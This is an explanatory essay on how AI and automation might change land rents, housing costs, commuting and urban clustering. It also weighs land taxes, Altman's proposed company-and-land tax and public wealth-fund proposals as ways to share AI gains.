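Korinek and Stiglitz discuss how innovators can keep their profits. Patents protect them for a time, and a company may stay dominant after a patent expires if its product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Trammell and Patel expect a growing part of the gains to go to companies whose shares ordinary people can't buy. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today.

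Technology that saves land lowers rents only if people don't want all the extra output, as happened with food. In the derivation, if a new factory design lets each acre do the work of two, the acre also earns twice the rent, because companies add machines until they have used the extra capacity. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that if land became the main limit on growth, inventors would concentrate on saving it, and the pace of those inventions would set the pace of growth.

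### Whether people spend less on what machines make

The derivation assumes that people always want more of everything. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, dropped that assumption and found that automation can raise or lower the rent on a fixed good such as land. The paper is purely theoretical, and its numerical results are simulations that use no data on actual rents or spending.

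In the model, people divide their resources between goods that machines make, a good in fixed supply and everything else. Total rent on the fixed good is:

rent = (β / γ) × (M − qX)

M is the total amount of resources other than land, q is the cost of one automated good, and X is now the number of automated goods people buy. β and γ measure how much people value the fixed good and everything else, respectively. Since M doesn't change, rent rises only if total spending on automated goods, qX, falls, and cheaper goods alone don't guarantee this.

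In the table, M is 100, β / γ is 0.2, and automated goods become half as expensive.

| | Spending on automated goods | Rent on the fixed good |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 12 |
| People buy 50% more | 30 | 14 |
| People buy twice as much | 40 | 12 |
| People buy three times as much | 60 | 8 |

When people have enough of what machines make, they spend the savings competing for land. But if low prices lead them to buy far more of it, the extra production uses up resources that would otherwise have gone toward higher rents. Companies have spent much more on AI as it has improved, which in this model would hold rents down for now. However, much of that spending is investment, which the model leaves out.

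Rent in this example can never exceed 20, however cheap automated goods become, because the other resources are fixed at 100. In the earlier derivation, rent has no limit because machines can produce everything except land, including more machines. If human attention or some other resource stays scarce, landowners have to share the gains with the people who supply it, and a limit on rent is the more realistic result.

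In the same model, chips may not stay valuable. If better software lets the same chips do more work and people want only a limited amount of that work, the rent on the chips disappears. The rent lasts only if the number of chips continues to limit what people can buy. Song acknowledges that the model omits construction, migration and companies with market power, each of which could change the result for land.

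### Cheaper homes and longer commutes

Robots could make homes much cheaper to build, but landowners may receive the saving. In the earlier example, a home sells for $600,000 and costs $400,000 to build, so the plot is worth $200,000. If robots halve the building cost and the city still allows only one home on each plot, the price stays at $600,000 because the supply of homes hasn't grown, and the plot's value rises to $400,000. If the city lets builders add homes, competition pushes prices down, and the plot's value falls below its original $200,000 once a home sells for less than $400,000.

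Many people doubt that construction will become much cheaper. Furth (2023), in *Hopefully, AI will create a perpetual housing crisis*, argues that building relies on workers who solve physical problems that differ from site to site, so AI will help construction less than almost any other industry. People who save money on healthcare and education would then spend a larger share of their income on housing. *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* summarises the view that land-use policy causes most housing problems and that AI won't change that policy.

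Furth's prediction about spending is less certain than his point about building. Finlay and Williams found that households spend a smaller share on housing as they get richer, so that share will rise only if homes become expensive enough to outweigh this. If construction stays slow and costly, some of the extra money will go to plumbers and electricians instead of landowners.

Self-driving cars could lower the rents that central landowners collect. Suppose being able to work or rest on the way lowers the yearly cost of commuting in the one-centre city from $1,000 to $600 per kilometre. If all cities get the cars at about the same time, so that few people move between them, every land rent in the city falls by 40%. Owners of land beyond the old edge would gain if the city spread out.

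The relief would probably be temporary. At $600 per kilometre, people can travel 67% further for the same cost. Miles and Sefton found that travel has to improve half as fast as the economy grows to keep house prices flat. By that rule, the cars would offset about 34 years of growth at 3% a year, but only about ten years if AI raised growth to 10%. Congestion from more and longer car trips would also use up part of the saving.

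### Whether people would still cluster

Urban land would also lose value if AI weakened the benefits of clustering. In the optimally sized city described earlier, total land rent equals the agglomeration elasticity times output. If AI agents took over most office work and halved that elasticity from 0.05 to 0.025, land's share of output would also halve, and output would have to double to keep total rent unchanged.

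People also cluster for reasons other than office work. In GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), the transcript of a seminar, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman predicted that in many of the remaining jobs, customers would want contact with another person. People in those jobs would need to live near their customers. Altman also said that the desire for status has no limit, and people pay to live in fashionable neighbourhoods partly for status. Trammell and Patel are probably right that ordinary suburban land would lose some of its advantage, but the best locations in the largest cities could keep theirs even if the offices emptied.

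### Proposals to tax land

If landowners collect most of the gain from AI, a land tax could help share it. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that a government can tax the owners of fixed resources without reducing output, because a tax doesn't reduce the amount of land. It could then compensate workers who lost income, so that everyone would be better off. Korinek's *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution* (2021) gives the example of a tax on increases in land prices. Taxing only the increases would spare people who had just bought at a high price, but officials would need reliable valuations from before the boom.

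In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) proposed taxing companies and land because he expected them to make up most of the value in an AI economy. Each year, large companies would pay about 2.5% of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay about 2.5% of their land's value in cash. A national fund would distribute the proceeds, which he thought could reach $13,500 a year for each American adult within a decade.

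The land part would raise less than 2.5% of current land prices, because the tax would lower those prices. In the earlier example, a plot with a rent of $10,000 a year cost $333,000. A 2.5% tax would cut its price to about $182,000 and collect about $4,500 a year, or 45% of the rent. If urban land rents are 5% to 9% of GDP, the tax would raise roughly 2% to 4% of GDP, compared with the third or so of GDP that rich countries collect in all taxes.

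Trammell and Patel agree that taxing land is efficient, and add that owners can't move it abroad. That advantage would grow if machines did most of the work, because higher returns would let companies shift capital between countries faster. Suppose a company starts with equal amounts of capital in a high-tax and a low-tax country, and puts all its new investment in the low-tax one. If investment earns 5% a year, the company takes almost a decade to have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. If it earns 100%, that takes only one year. Trammell and Patel still reject land taxes as the main remedy for inequality, because no tax can take more than the land earns. They prefer a progressive tax on all capital, though they admit that countries would struggle to coordinate one.

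Land taxes can also fall on the wrong people. Real estate makes up about half of the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, according to Trammell and Patel, while a large part of the AI gains may go to people who hold shares in private companies. In Song's model, making land ownership more equal can increase inequality if the people who own land have little else. Paying everyone an equal amount from the tax revenue would probably still leave most poorer homeowners better off, since they own little land in total, but some would lose.

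At the GovAI seminar, Altman called his policy ideas a starting point and said they were probably bad. William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, liked the aim of making everybody an owner and thought land and companies were good targets for a tax. He warned that people would move their money into gold, art and yachts to avoid it. This matters less for land than for companies, because somebody always has to own the land. Gale suggested a consumption tax with a basic income as a simpler alternative.

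Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, also favours shifting taxes towards consumption and argues that workers may need less compensation than people fear. He cites an extreme scenario by Anthropic's economists in which AI raises GDP by 32% by 2030 and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Total pay hardly changes because workers get a smaller share of a larger economy. But if land rents rose in step with GDP, the average renter would lose about 2.6% of their purchasing power, and office workers, whose pay falls in the scenario, would lose more.

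Recent American proposals focus on companies. An OpenAI policy paper from April 2026 suggested a public wealth fund that AI companies would help set up and that would pay returns directly to citizens. Fortune (2026) called this the paper's most radical idea. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) reports estimates that companies might donate between 1% and 5% of their shares, while a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders would make contributions compulsory. If Trammell and Patel are right about where the income will go, such a fund would target the gains better than a land tax. But it would miss them if competition pushed AI companies' profits down and land rents up. Altman's original plan covered that case by taxing both companies and land.
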